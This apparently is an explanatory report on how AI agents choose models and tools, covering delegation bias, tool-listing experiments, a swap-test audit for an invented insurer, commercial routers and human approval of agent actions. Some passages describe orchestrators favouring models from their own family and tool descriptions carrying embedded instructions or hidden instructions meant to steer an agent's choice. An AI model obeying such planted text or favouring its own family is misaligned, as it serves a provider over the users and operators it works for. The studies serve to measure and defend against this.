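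Some orchestrators delegate more often to models from their own family. In *DecisionBench*, GPT-5.5 delegated to other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though over only 52 delegations. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked other Google models less often than chance would predict. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the family labels on sub-agents changed which sub-agents' answers an orchestrator obtained. The label therefore has an influence of its own, so when an orchestrator prefers its own family, it may not be only because those models are the best choice.

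Orchestrators can also call a cheap model or a strong one too often. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave several models a set of other models to call. GPT-5 mostly called the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, fell from 35.1 percent with only basic tools, such as web search, to 21.2 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small model, relied heavily on GPT-5, which raised its score from 4.7 to 30.6 percent and its average cost per question from 1.3 to 27.6 cents.

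Su and colleagues then trained a small model to orchestrate, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost and speed. It scored 37.1 percent at an average of 9.2 cents. All these models are now old, and most of the team worked at NVIDIA, which has an interest in the idea. Still, the result suggests that the biases come from using models that weren't trained to orchestrate, and that training can reduce them.

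Besides picking a model, an agent may also have to set a token budget. In a small test on mathematics problems, *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) found that a prompted model chose roughly the right model for the work but not the right budget.

### Looking up models instead of remembering them

OpenRouter offers an MCP server that gives a coding agent current information about models. The agent can search the catalogue by price, benchmark score or success rate in calling tools, and see which models customers use most for each type of task. It can also send a prompt to any model and look up what the reply cost. OpenRouter says the server directs the agent to this live data for any question about which model to use, so that the agent doesn't recommend one from memory.

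This resembles the condition that worked best in *DecisionBench*, where orchestrators looked up measured results when they needed them. But the data is less specific, because none of it comes from the insurer's own questions.

OpenRouter intends developers to use the server while building an application. The finished application calls its models through OpenRouter's ordinary interface, so a developer usually writes the name of the model the agent recommends into the code, where a colleague can review it.

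The agent can send test prompts itself, and these cost money, so the key that OpenRouter issues for the connection expires after seven days and has a $10 spending cap, which the user can change when approving the key. At the invented insurer's prices, $10 would pay for asking all three models about 160 questions. That is enough to rule out a bad candidate, but the insurer's full test of 1,000 questions would need a cap of at least $62.

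## Testing how agents pick among listed tools

Agents can compare prices and benchmark scores when they look up models through OpenRouter, but they usually find no such data when they need an email tool. They see only each tool's listing, not its code or a record of past failures, so they have to choose based on what the provider wrote rather than on measured performance.

This causes little trouble when every tool does something different. But suppose the invented insurer has admitted two email tools, com.example/mailer and org.example/courier (also invented). Both can send a customer a written confirmation, and the request gives no reason to prefer either. Several groups of researchers have studied such cases by changing one part of a listing and counting how often the agent's choice changes.

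### Parameters matter more than names

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, started from 367,174 tools in five MCP directories. Tools for the same task often looked alike except in their parameters. Of 288 different email tools, 169 were named "send_email", and those 169 used 78 different sets of parameters. Only 15 percent of the 169 used the most common set (to, subject, body, cc and bcc). A programmer would read the parameters to learn how to use a tool that somebody has already chosen. Li and colleagues tested whether differences in parameters also affect which tool an agent chooses.

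The experiment used variants of tools for five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. The candidates in each comparison differed in only one field: server name, tool name, description or parameter schema. Five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose among two, three or five candidates. Each task had 50 requests, and each candidate appeared equally often in each position.

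Li and colleagues analysed the picks with a conditional logit model, a standard method for studying choices among several options. It scores each candidate by adding a value for its version of the field to a value for its place in the list, and it finds the values that best reproduce the observed picks. The model converts scores to chances with the same formula as the router trained on people's votes, so a candidate that leads its only rival by 1 again has a 73 percent chance of being picked. Because position has its own value, the model does not count the advantage of being listed first as an effect of the tool's description.

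Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Among effects clearly different from zero in the three-tool comparisons, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names. When two tools are in equally good positions, a tool with a lead of 3.82 is picked 98 percent of the time, and one with a lead of 1.48 is picked 81 percent of the time. Tool names seldom mattered. Descriptions that explained the parameters helped in most comparisons, though in the email task they helped mainly when few rival tools had them.

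The clearest example comes from the email task, in which Li and colleagues renamed the field "to" as "recipient_id" in one of two otherwise equal tools. The models then picked that tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials, compared with 35 to 51 percent when the field was renamed "receiver". The models were not simply matching words, since "receiver" appeared in none of the requests. More likely, "recipient_id" suggests an internal customer number, which the model doesn't have, instead of an email address. The drop for "recipient_id" largely disappeared when both tools had a short description of each field.

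The models also tended to pick tools with separate input fields over tools with a single field. When the task was to create a GitHub issue (a report of a bug or planned change), they picked tools with separate fields for owner, repository, title and text over tools with one catch-all field in at least 93 percent of trials. The wording of the request affected this preference. In another GitHub task, all five models picked separate fields less often when the user wrote the owner and repository as a single path, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with one field.

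In all these comparisons, every candidate could do the job. Li and colleagues also tested two email tools, only one of which had an optional field for sending copies. When the request asked for a copy, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second in the list. So the models' choices do depend on what the schema shows a tool can do. But when the tool with the copy field also used "recipient_id", three of the five models picked it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials and otherwise picked a tool that could not send the copy. If this happened at the insurer, a customer's broker might never hear about a claim, even though a suitable tool was listed.

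The models answered single requests with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. An agent that reasons at length or is halfway through a larger task might choose differently.

### Praise in the description

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether sales language changes which tool a model picks. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. The main studies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini ("nano" and "mini" below).

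The strength of Wang's evidence varies. Wang preregistered the main studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data so that nobody could choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Wang kept this plan in the project's own repository rather than with a third party. The preregistered results are still provisional because blind raters have not finished checking whether any of the praise contains a verifiable claim. An earlier set of experiments with more models was exploratory and had no such plan. Wang chose other analyses after seeing the data.

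In the preregistered praise study, Wang added four kinds of praise to one listing: superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of good results. The praise, such as "A favorite among developers" for a weather tool, did not describe what the tool could do. It raised nano's picks of that tool from 53 to 96 percent and mini's from 47 to 90 percent, about 43 points for each. A verifiable specification, such as the forecast's resolution, raised nano's picks by 28 points and mini's by 40, about as much as a single superlative did.

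Nano's figures come from 11 areas of use, such as web search and calendar booking, and mini's from only three. Wang kept three further areas sealed until the analysis was final. In those areas, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and about 31 for mini. But no single kind of praise had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, so the preregistered hypotheses about praise failed there. The sealed test was small and could reliably detect only effects of 16 points or more, so it provides little evidence about weaker ones.

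Praise does more damage when the praised tool can't do the job. Wang's preregistered test of this had mixed results. Across all kinds of missing capability, the combined praise raised picks of the unsuitable tool by 13 points for nano and 14 for mini, but only mini met the preregistered standard for support. In the sealed areas, only nano met it.

In a post hoc split of the results, all the errors involved numbers. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, nano picked it in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with praise. Mini's share rose from 0 to 21 percent, with the increase confined to two areas of use.

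Email was one of the milder cases. Nano had to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in one message, using a tool limited to either 3 or 500 recipients. It never picked the 3-recipient tool without praise, but picked it in 20 percent of trials with praise. It did much worse with a 300 MB file and limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, picking the 5 MB tool in 50 percent of trials without praise and 80 percent with it. Converting units may have made that comparison harder, though Wang notes that six areas with numeric limits are too few to establish the cause.

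Wang's exploratory experiments suggest that praise also affects larger models. All five models tested favoured sales copy over a neutral description, from 68 percent of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3. These percentages probably overstate the effect of praise alone, because the sales copy was also longer, some of it hinted at real capabilities, and Wang ran the experiment in areas where earlier tests had shown large effects.

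*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used cruder methods on older models. The models chose between two copies of the same tool, one of which had an edited description. The edit added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and told the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. With several edits together, including a usage example and the claim "Trusted by OpenAI", the ratio exceeded eleven to one. Unlike Wang's praise, the added sentence contains an instruction, so models may have chosen the edited copy partly because they were following that instruction. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most sensitive to such sentences, so reasoning doesn't seem to protect a model from them.

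Another study, *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found little sign that promotional wording matters. It used 50 real tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, sorted into ten groups of five that do the same job. For the three models reported, the number of promotional words in a tool's listing correlated only weakly with how often the model picked that tool (0.09 to 0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

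The two results are compatible. With 50 tools, a correlation below about 0.28 can't be distinguished from chance. Real listings also differ in many ways at once, whereas Wang added praise to listings that were otherwise equivalent. Praise can therefore decide which of two similar tools a model picks and still explain little about which real tools models prefer.

### Position in the list

Wang's preregistered study also included pairs of identical listings. Nano and mini each picked the first tool about 86 percent of the time, which put it about 72 points ahead of the second. Faghih and colleagues had seen the same pattern with identical tools. GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent, and the small Qwen model never used the second one correctly.

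A tool's position in the list matters most when the listings give a model few other ways to tell the tools apart. In Li and colleagues' order-placing task, all five models picked the first of two tools in at least 92 percent of trials when the tools differed only in server name or tool name. Differences in parameters could override this preference, at least for some models. In Wang's study, nano no longer favored the first position whenever a coverage limit ruled out one of the tools.

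Models don't always prefer the first tool listed. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21 percent of the time. Yet when Li and colleagues gave the same model two order-placing tools that differed only in server name, tool name or description, it picked the first every time. The preference must therefore depend on the tools, the instructions or the settings as well as the model. The insurer has to measure its model's position bias in its own application, because it can't rely on a published figure to correct for it.

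### Real providers and simulated shops

To see whether models favour particular providers, Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models 100 requests for each of ten groups of five tools, rotating the order so that each tool came first equally often. They measured bias as the share of picks that would have to move for all five tools to be used equally. If one tool got 60 percent of the picks and the other four got 10 percent each, the bias would be 40 percent. Averaged over the ten groups, bias was between 25 and 37 percent, depending on the model.

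Most of the models favoured the same tools, so the same provider may still get most of the calls after an operator changes models. The best predictor of a pick was how closely the wording of a tool's description matched the request. But the listing features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured, including this one, explained less than 40 percent of the variation in picks. Training may explain some of the rest. When the researchers trained a small model further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, the tool's share of picks rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. A provider whose product appears widely on the web could therefore have an advantage that isn't visible in its listing.

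Online shops offer a partial test of whether better information about quality would solve the problem, because their products come with prices and customer ratings. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports an experiment with AI shopping agents in a simulated shop called ACES. The agents responded to price, ratings and reviews in sensible directions, but the strength of their responses varied widely between models. A product's position still had a large effect, and the preferred position differed between models. An "Overall Pick" tag greatly increased a product's chances of being chosen, while a "Sponsored" tag reduced them.

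The experiment suggests that adding performance data to tool listings would help but would not remove the effect of order. It also shows that whoever awards the "Overall Pick" tag or decides which product comes first can redirect purchases without changing any product. Sellers may also have to adjust their listings when a model is upgraded, because the upgrade can change what the model buys.

ACES has agents only on the buying side. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulation of markets with agents on both sides. Researchers can use it to test whether fake credentials, psychological persuasion or hidden instructions distort the outcome, and whether buying agents favour offers based on their order. An insurer whose assistant negotiates with repair firms' agents would need this kind of test, because the text that influences its assistant would arrive during the conversation,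 and staff couldn't review it beforehand as they could a listing.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Wang tested several ways of reducing the influence of sales language. The table gives changes in percentage points. The first three rows show how much more or less often agents picked the tool that could do the job when the other tool's numeric limit was too small, so a higher figure is better. In the last three, a lower figure means that agents picked the promoted tool less often.

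| Remedy | Change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show limits as separate fields, keep the sales text | Nano +26, mini no clear change | Post hoc |
| Then hide the sales text | Nano +13, mini +13 | Post hoc |
| Both steps together | Nano +38, mini +11 | Preregistered, provisional |
| "Sponsored" label | −26 to −34 in four models, −3 in DeepSeek-V3 | Exploratory |
| Three-star "commercial partner" rating | −13 to −42 in five models | Exploratory |
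| Warning in the model's instructions | Claude −12, no clear change in four others | Exploratory |

Structured fields are the most promising format for tool listings. In Wang's test, each listing had one line for the tool's function and another for its limit, such as "Maximum recipients per message: 500". With these fields and no sales text, the nano model picked the capable tool in 88 percent of trials, up from 49 percent with ordinary prose and praise. The mini model's rate rose from 89 to 100 percent.

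The fields seem to help mainly by reducing the effect of praise. In a post hoc comparison, nano already picked the capable tool in 84 percent of trials when the listing was in ordinary prose without praise. An operator who can't restructure a listing could therefore get much of the benefit by deleting the praise.

The "Sponsored" label substantially affected most models, as in the shopping experiment, but four of the five models still picked the promoted tool more than half the time. Labels also depend on somebody disclosing the payment, and few of the advertising servers that Pouryousef and colleagues found did so clearly. Warning the models that some of the tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, so an operator shouldn't rely on a sentence in the instructions. All three results come from three consumer areas with large effects, and some might disappear in a broader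 test.

Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of a good position evenly, so no provider gains from always coming first, but it doesn't make any individual pick better. Blankenstein and colleagues went further and took the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model listed the tools that could handle the request, then a program picked one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut their combined measure of provider and position bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, the smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out about 11 percent of the suitable ones.

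Random choice is fair to providers, but it ignores differences that matter to the insurer. One email tool may deliver messages more reliably than another, for example. Random choice would also send customers' data to two companies for no benefit. If mailer and courier do the same job, the insurer should test both, keep the better one and disconnect the other. It needs a way to choose between them only if each can do something the other can't.

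Faghih and colleagues propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. They didn't test the proposal. The record would have to show whether calls succeeded, because a count of past calls would reproduce the biases that led to them.

Providers are unlikely to remove the praise themselves. Wang shows why with a simple model of two equivalent tools, using post hoc estimates for nano. If neither provider uses praise, each gets 500 of every 1,000 calls. Praise multiplies a tool's odds by about 23, so a provider who adds it alone gets about 958 calls and leaves the other with 42. If both add it, each gets 500 again but has also paid for the copywriting. A provider who then dropped the praise alone would lose about 458 calls.

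Wang concludes that registries should show limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the listing order. The official MCP Registry holds no tool descriptions, so there the application, or a gateway between it and the servers, has to rewrite the text. The insurer controls its own application, so it can do this without waiting for anyone else. Its staff can replace each provider's description with a plain one, state limits in the units that requests use, and add a short explanation to each parameter.

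Someone still has to check that the fields are true, which Wang didn't test. The insurer can check a recipient limit by sending one message to 120 test addresses.

### A swap test for the claims assistant's email tools

An auditor can use a swap test to find out why an assistant prefers one tool over another. The auditor exchanges one feature between the two tools, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the assistant's picks follow the feature. Reading the assistant's explanations isn't enough. Blankenstein and colleagues found that, in the short reasoning their models wrote before each call, the models often gave no explicit reason for picking a particular tool.

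The auditor first needs the exact input that the assistant's model receives, including its instructions, all the listings and their order. The test should run on a copy of the application that records each tool call without carrying it out, so no customer gets an email. It also needs about 50 realistic requests that either tool could handle, such as confirming that a form has arrived. None should name a tool or provider.

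The model then answers every request four times, with mailer listed first in two runs and courier first in the other two. In one run of each pair, the tools keep their own descriptions, and in the other the descriptions are swapped. The tools keep their names and parameters throughout, so if a swapped description mentions a parameter by name, the auditor has to change that name to match the tool it now describes. Both descriptions must also be true of both tools for these requests, or the test would measure whether the model acts on a false statement.

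Suppose the invented insurer's auditor gets the following results.

| Share of picks going to mailer | Mailer listed first | Mailer listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool has its own description | 90% | 50% |
| Descriptions swapped | 60% | 20% |

Moving mailer from first to second place lowers its share of picks by 40 points in both rows, which is the effect of position. Giving mailer the other tool's description lowers its share by 30 points in both columns, which is the effect of the description. Mailer's average share over the four runs is 55 percent, 5 points more than an even split. Those 5 points would come from the names, the parameters or what the model learned in training.

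The 200 calls would cost about $10 with the insurer's strong model. Each comparison is between two sets of 100 calls, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The effects of position and description are well above that, but the remaining 5-point difference is too small to show a preference for mailer's name or parameters. If that difference were larger, the auditor could swap the parameter schemas in another run, since the test copy never has to execute the calls.

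These results would show that the assistant isn't choosing on merit, but not that any customer had suffered, because both tools could do everything in the requests. The auditor therefore needs a second set of requests that only one tool can meet. Suppose only courier can send copies or accept more than three recipients. The auditor could write 20 requests for a copy to the customer's broker and 20 for one notice to 120 policyholders after a storm. Running each request with the tools listed in both orders takes 80 calls and costs $4.

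Here the assistant should pick courier every time. Wang's results suggest that errors about the number of recipients are most likely when only mailer's description contains praise. The auditor should count errors separately for each listing order, because being listed first doesn't always make the better tool more likely to be picked. When Wang put praise on the tool with too small a limit, nano picked the capable tool far more often when that tool was listed second. Even if the assistant picks correctly 80 times out of 80, its true error rate could still be nearly 4 percent.

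If the assistant fails on copies, the insurer should check the parameter names first. A field called "recipient_id" needs a description saying that it takes an email address. If the failures involve numbers of recipients, the insurer should remove the praise, put each tool's limit in a separate field and run the same requests again. If errors remain, ordinary code can count the recipients and remove any tool whose limit is too low before the model receives the list.

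The auditor should keep the requests and repeat the test whenever the model, a listing or the assistant's instructions change. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could shift a model's preferences, sometimes drastically. The test should also run on a schedule, because a provider can change a model without telling its users. In the researchers' own work, DeepSeek's picks at first varied unusually widely between runs because the company had silently replaced the model behind the address they were using.

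## Deciding which choices need a person

A swap test can show that an assistant picks its email tool partly by the tool's place in a list. The invented insurer could respond by having staff make or approve every pick, but for most requests this would cost more than the mistakes it prevents. If a staff member who costs $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to choose a model for one request, each choice costs 25 cents. That is five times the price of using the strong model for that request, so the insurer would do better to send everything to the strong model.

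People therefore have to use their judgement on the settings that govern thousands of choices, and on the few requests where one bad choice has serious consequences.

### Where human judgement has moved

| Judgement | When people picked the component | With automated selection | What lapses unless someone has the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which components are acceptable? | A developer looked over what providers offered | An administrator sets the pool | Reviewing the pool when a provider changes it |
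| What is a better answer worth? | A developer or user judged informally | An operator sets a weight, threshold or mode | Converting the setting into money and revising it when prices change |
| Which component suits this request? | A developer in advance, or a user with a menu | The software picks | Noticing that a request is unlike the ones in the router's tests |
| What happens if nobody chooses? | The application called the model named in its code | A vendor or administrator sets a default | Deciding again when the vendor changes what the default does |
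| Which requests are exceptions? | People noticed them as they chose | Someone writes rules for them | Adding the cases that the rules missed |

Automated selection most completely removes human judgement about individual requests. A claims handler who picks a model from a menu has to look at the question, and may notice that it concerns a type of policy nobody has tested the models on. A router picks a model without anyone looking at the question.

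Defaults are also easy to neglect. A vendor can change what an automatic mode does without renaming it, as GitHub and OpenRouter did, so a customer may be relying on a decision it made when the mode worked differently. The name can also be misleading from the start. In April 2026, according to GitHub, the Auto setting for Copilot's coding agent had only one model to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The insurer should write a person's name beside each entry in the last column.

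### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI built its router so that people wouldn't have to pick a model from a menu. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said publicly that he hated the menu, according to Zeff (2025) in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*. Before the launch, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon gave a more serious reason. He said the router would stop people such as doctors from accidentally staying on a weaker model, Techzine reported.

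The menu came back within a week. The table follows automatic switching, and the controls around it, through OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 switches between models automatically; paying users can also select GPT-5 Thinking |
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking; GPT-4o returns for paying users |
| 17 September 2025 | Plus, Business and Pro users can set how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons |
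| 3 October 2025 | The router starts sending conversations that show acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model |
| 12 November 2025 | Auto continues with GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go users lose automatic switching to reasoning |
| 17 March 2026 | Auto becomes a switch inside a "Configure" menu |
| 10 June 2026 | The menu lists levels of effort, such as Instant, Medium and High; users decide whether Instant may switch to Medium |
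| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro users get a slider for effort; OpenAI announces a "Think" button for Free and Go users |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro users lose automatic switching to reasoning; switching for safety remains |

The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* recalled in March 2026 that many users had found the router opaque from the start. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* similarly complained that two people with identical screens could be getting answers from different models. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who think to ask. Users couldn't rely on the screen either, because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, it didn't always show a thinking trace when Instant passed a question to the reasoning model.

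Selecting a model by hand didn't guarantee an answer from it either. Under the October 2025 change, a user who had selected another non-reasoning model could still get GPT-5 Instant if the conversation showed acute distress, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts. Usage limits also override users' choices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.

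Critics also suspected hidden downgrades, though the best-documented case didn't involve the router. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for Extended, which people select when they want more reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, after more than three weeks, and reported the changes in a release notes entry dated the same day.

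An employer can also set a router to use a smaller model. While GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* described a setting that sent Auto's reasoning requests to Thinking mini, a smaller model that used no credits. Employees who wanted the larger model for those requests had to select it themselves, if their workspace allowed it.

People disagreed most about the December 2025 change. OpenAI said it was removing automatic switching for free users "to maximize choice". Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer is often better. Free users could still select Thinking for a hard question, but the software no longer selected it for them, which mattered most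 to people who never opened the menu.

By October 2026, the original router did little for individual subscribers beyond safety switching and fallbacks at usage limits. ChatGPT Business kept a setting that lets Instant use additional thinking automatically. Some of the choice about when to reason had also moved into the models. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, could reason briefly about harder questions, so users had no switch between models to see or override.

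OpenAI handled one later default more carefully. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved people who had selected "Latest" to it at the same effort level, and left those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol on that model. This distinguishes people who want a particular model from those who have left the choice to OpenAI.

### Copilot, Cursor and the savings

While OpenAI was withdrawing its router, the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor were expanding theirs. Copilot's Auto and Cursor Router, which Cursor launched in July 2026, both assess the task before choosing a model. One likely reason is that a person using ChatGPT can choose a model once per question, whereas a coding agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task.

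| | Copilot's Auto | Cursor Router |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The chosen model's rate, less 10% on paid plans | The chosen model's list price, by September 2026 |
| Name of the model | Appears when a user hovers over a chat response | Does not appear with the response unless an administrator turns it on |
| Switching to a fixed model | At any time | At any time, unless an administrator locks the menu to Auto |
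| Control of the pool | Administrators' model policies apply | Enterprise administrators can block models, but the router needs Cursor Grok 4.5 |
| Vendor's claim | Uses tokens more efficiently with no loss of quality | Costs 31–52% less than a single frontier model with no loss of quality |

Both quality claims come from the vendors' own tests, and neither router was among the six that Wang, White and colleagues compared with a random mix.

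Copilot's customers keep most of the savings from automatic model selection. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026), Auto charges the published rate of the model it selects, less a 10 percent discount for paid subscribers. If Auto picks a model that would cost 10 cents for a task, the subscriber pays 9 cents. GitHub also benefits because Auto can steer work towards models with spare capacity.

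Part of the saving comes from limiting which models Auto can choose. When task-based selection reached VS Code in May 2026, GitHub restricted Auto to models that used at most one "premium request", its billing unit, per call. Auto therefore didn't compare every available model, and it couldn't choose one above that limit even for the hardest tasks.

Cursor's pricing has changed more. Its old Auto mode charged a fixed price per token, whichever model answered. Suppose a customer paid $1 for work that cost Cursor 80 cents with one model and 20 cents with another. By choosing the cheaper model, Cursor would earn 60 cents more, while the customer would save nothing and might get a worse result. In return, the customer got a predictable bill.

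Cursor Router replaced this with three modes. At launch, Cost kept the fixed price, while Balance and Intelligence charged the rate of whichever model the router picked. Cursor estimated that these two modes cost about twice as much as Cost on average. On launch day, a customer wrote on Cursor's forum that his Auto setting had moved to Balance and begun charging frontier rates, and that he had seen no notice in the product or by email. By September, Cursor was charging list prices in all three modes. Individual plans didn't include the router and still had the fixed-price version in August, according to a reply in *Cursor Auto Mode in 2026-Aug* (2026).

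The customer's complaint and Cursor's claim of 31 to 52 percent savings can both be right because they use different baselines. Suppose some work costs $10 with a frontier model, $6 with Balance and $3 with the old Auto. A team that switches from the frontier model to Balance saves $4, while a team that used the old Auto and didn't notice the change pays $3 more.

Charging the chosen model's price removes the vendor's reason to pick a needlessly cheap model. But a vendor that earns a margin on every token may then profit from picking a needlessly expensive one. ChatGPT's flat subscriptions create the opposite incentive, because each long answer costs OpenAI money and brings in no extra revenue. The company choosing the model therefore has a financial interest in the choice, and customers need some way to check it. These incentives don't prove that any vendor tuned its router for profit.

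Cursor makes it harder than GitHub does to see which model was used. It recommends hiding the model's name so that a familiar brand doesn't sway people's judgment of the results, which is reasonable. The name does appear on the bill, but a team that pays a different price for each model should be able to see which one it is paying for while it can still judge the answer. A reply in *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?* confirms that Cursor doesn't keep a separate public list of the models in Auto or share the router's step-by-step logic.

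### Do people choose when they can?

Supporters of automatic selection say that people choose models badly or not at all. There is some evidence that they don't choose. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that users largely ignored the model switcher. When OpenAI removed the Thinking Light setting in June 2026, TheWinCentral reported that fewer than 1 percent of paying subscribers had used it. TheWinCentral is a weak source, though, and one unpopular setting is little evidence about the others.

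Showing that people choose badly is harder, because it requires comparing the answers they got with those another model would have given. The choice has become difficult, though. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes three models that eligible users can combine with different reasoning settings. It advises starting with the best available model at its lowest setting and raising the setting if the answer disappoints. This works for a clumsy paragraph but not for a confidently stated mistake about an insurance policy, because a customer who doesn't notice the mistake has no reason to raise the setting.

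If few people change a setting, whoever sets the default in effect chooses for nearly everyone. This strengthens both the case for a good router and the critics' case for disclosing what the router does.

The argument from volume is stronger. In the earlier example, 128 sub-agents took 100 steps each, or 12,800 steps in total. At five seconds per approval, a person would need nearly 18 hours to approve a single round of delegation. Nobody can supervise such a system call by call, so the critics' demand for control has to mean control over pools, limits and exceptions.

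Their complaint about blurred responsibility still holds despite this argument. When a team pays for GPT-5.6 Sol through Balance, Cursor built the classifier, an administrator left the router on, and a developer typed the request. None of them chose Sol, and each can blame the others. The team can settle this in advance by making one person responsible for the setting and its bill.

### How carefully people approve

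A person can still approve a choice that an automated system makes. Most of the evidence on approvals comes from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands or submit code for review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, typically by turning on a mode that allows everything. In 31, including some of the same cases, the user approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These figures don't show how risky automatic approval is, because the reports leave out the times it caused no problems.

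People also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of code written by agents and found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by Devin, another coding agent. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least 5 points, 65 percent approved more and the rest approved less. Some of the increase may be justified because the agents improved, but the paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into their comments suggests that habit also contributed.

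In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work and intervened, which could be a better use of their attention. This only helps if they can interrupt the agent before it does damage.

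Vendors can turn such habits into defaults. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70 percent of people using ChatGPT's Health feature let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI then made each user's general permission setting the default for new connections. Unless the user has changed that setting, ChatGPT asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to someone else. This saves most people a prompt they didn't want, but the minority who want to be asked now have to find the setting.

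Asking a person about every choice can be unsafe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second system's reviewer is likely to approve a dangerous action out of fatigue. The paper also measured how well people agree on which actions are risky. Their agreement on 125 actions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Staff will therefore interpret an instruction to "escalate risky actions" differently, so an operator should write down which actions it covers.

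### A procedure for reserving choices

The insurer can estimate when an approval is worth its cost. Suppose an approval takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. If the software picks wrongly in 2 percent of cases and the approver catches half of those errors, approvals prevent an error in 1 percent of cases, so they are worth $1 each only if an error costs more than $100. If a tired approver catches a tenth of the errors, the threshold rises to $500.

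The insurer should sort its requests into types and put four questions to each type.

1. How much harm would a wrong choice do? If it would cost less than the threshold, staff shouldn't approve individual picks. They can still set a fixed rule, which costs almost nothing per request.
2. Can staff undo the action before it does harm? If so, the software can act first and staff can check a sample afterwards. If not, any check has to come before the action.
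3. Would the choice send sensitive data to a company that doesn't already hold it? A person should decide whether that company may receive such data before the component enters the pool.
4. Is the component, its version or the type of request new? If so, a person should approve the first uses, perhaps 50. Even 50 correct picks in a row are consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6 percent, so sampling should continue afterwards.

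The questions about data and novelty mainly concern the component, so one careful decision can cover thousands of requests. Harm and reversibility depend on what the assistant is about to do, so they can justify interrupting a person each time. The law may also require a person's involvement, even when these factors don't justify it.

The table applies the questions to three invented requests.

| | "Has my form arrived?" | "Does my policy cover the old leak?" | "Email me my medical report and copy in my broker" |
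|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | The customer asks again | $20 on average, much more for a large claim | A stranger may read medical details, or the broker may miss a deadline |
| Can staff undo it? | Yes | Yes, until the customer acts on the answer | No |
| Sensitive data | Little | Some, within approved models | Medical data, sent through an outside tool |
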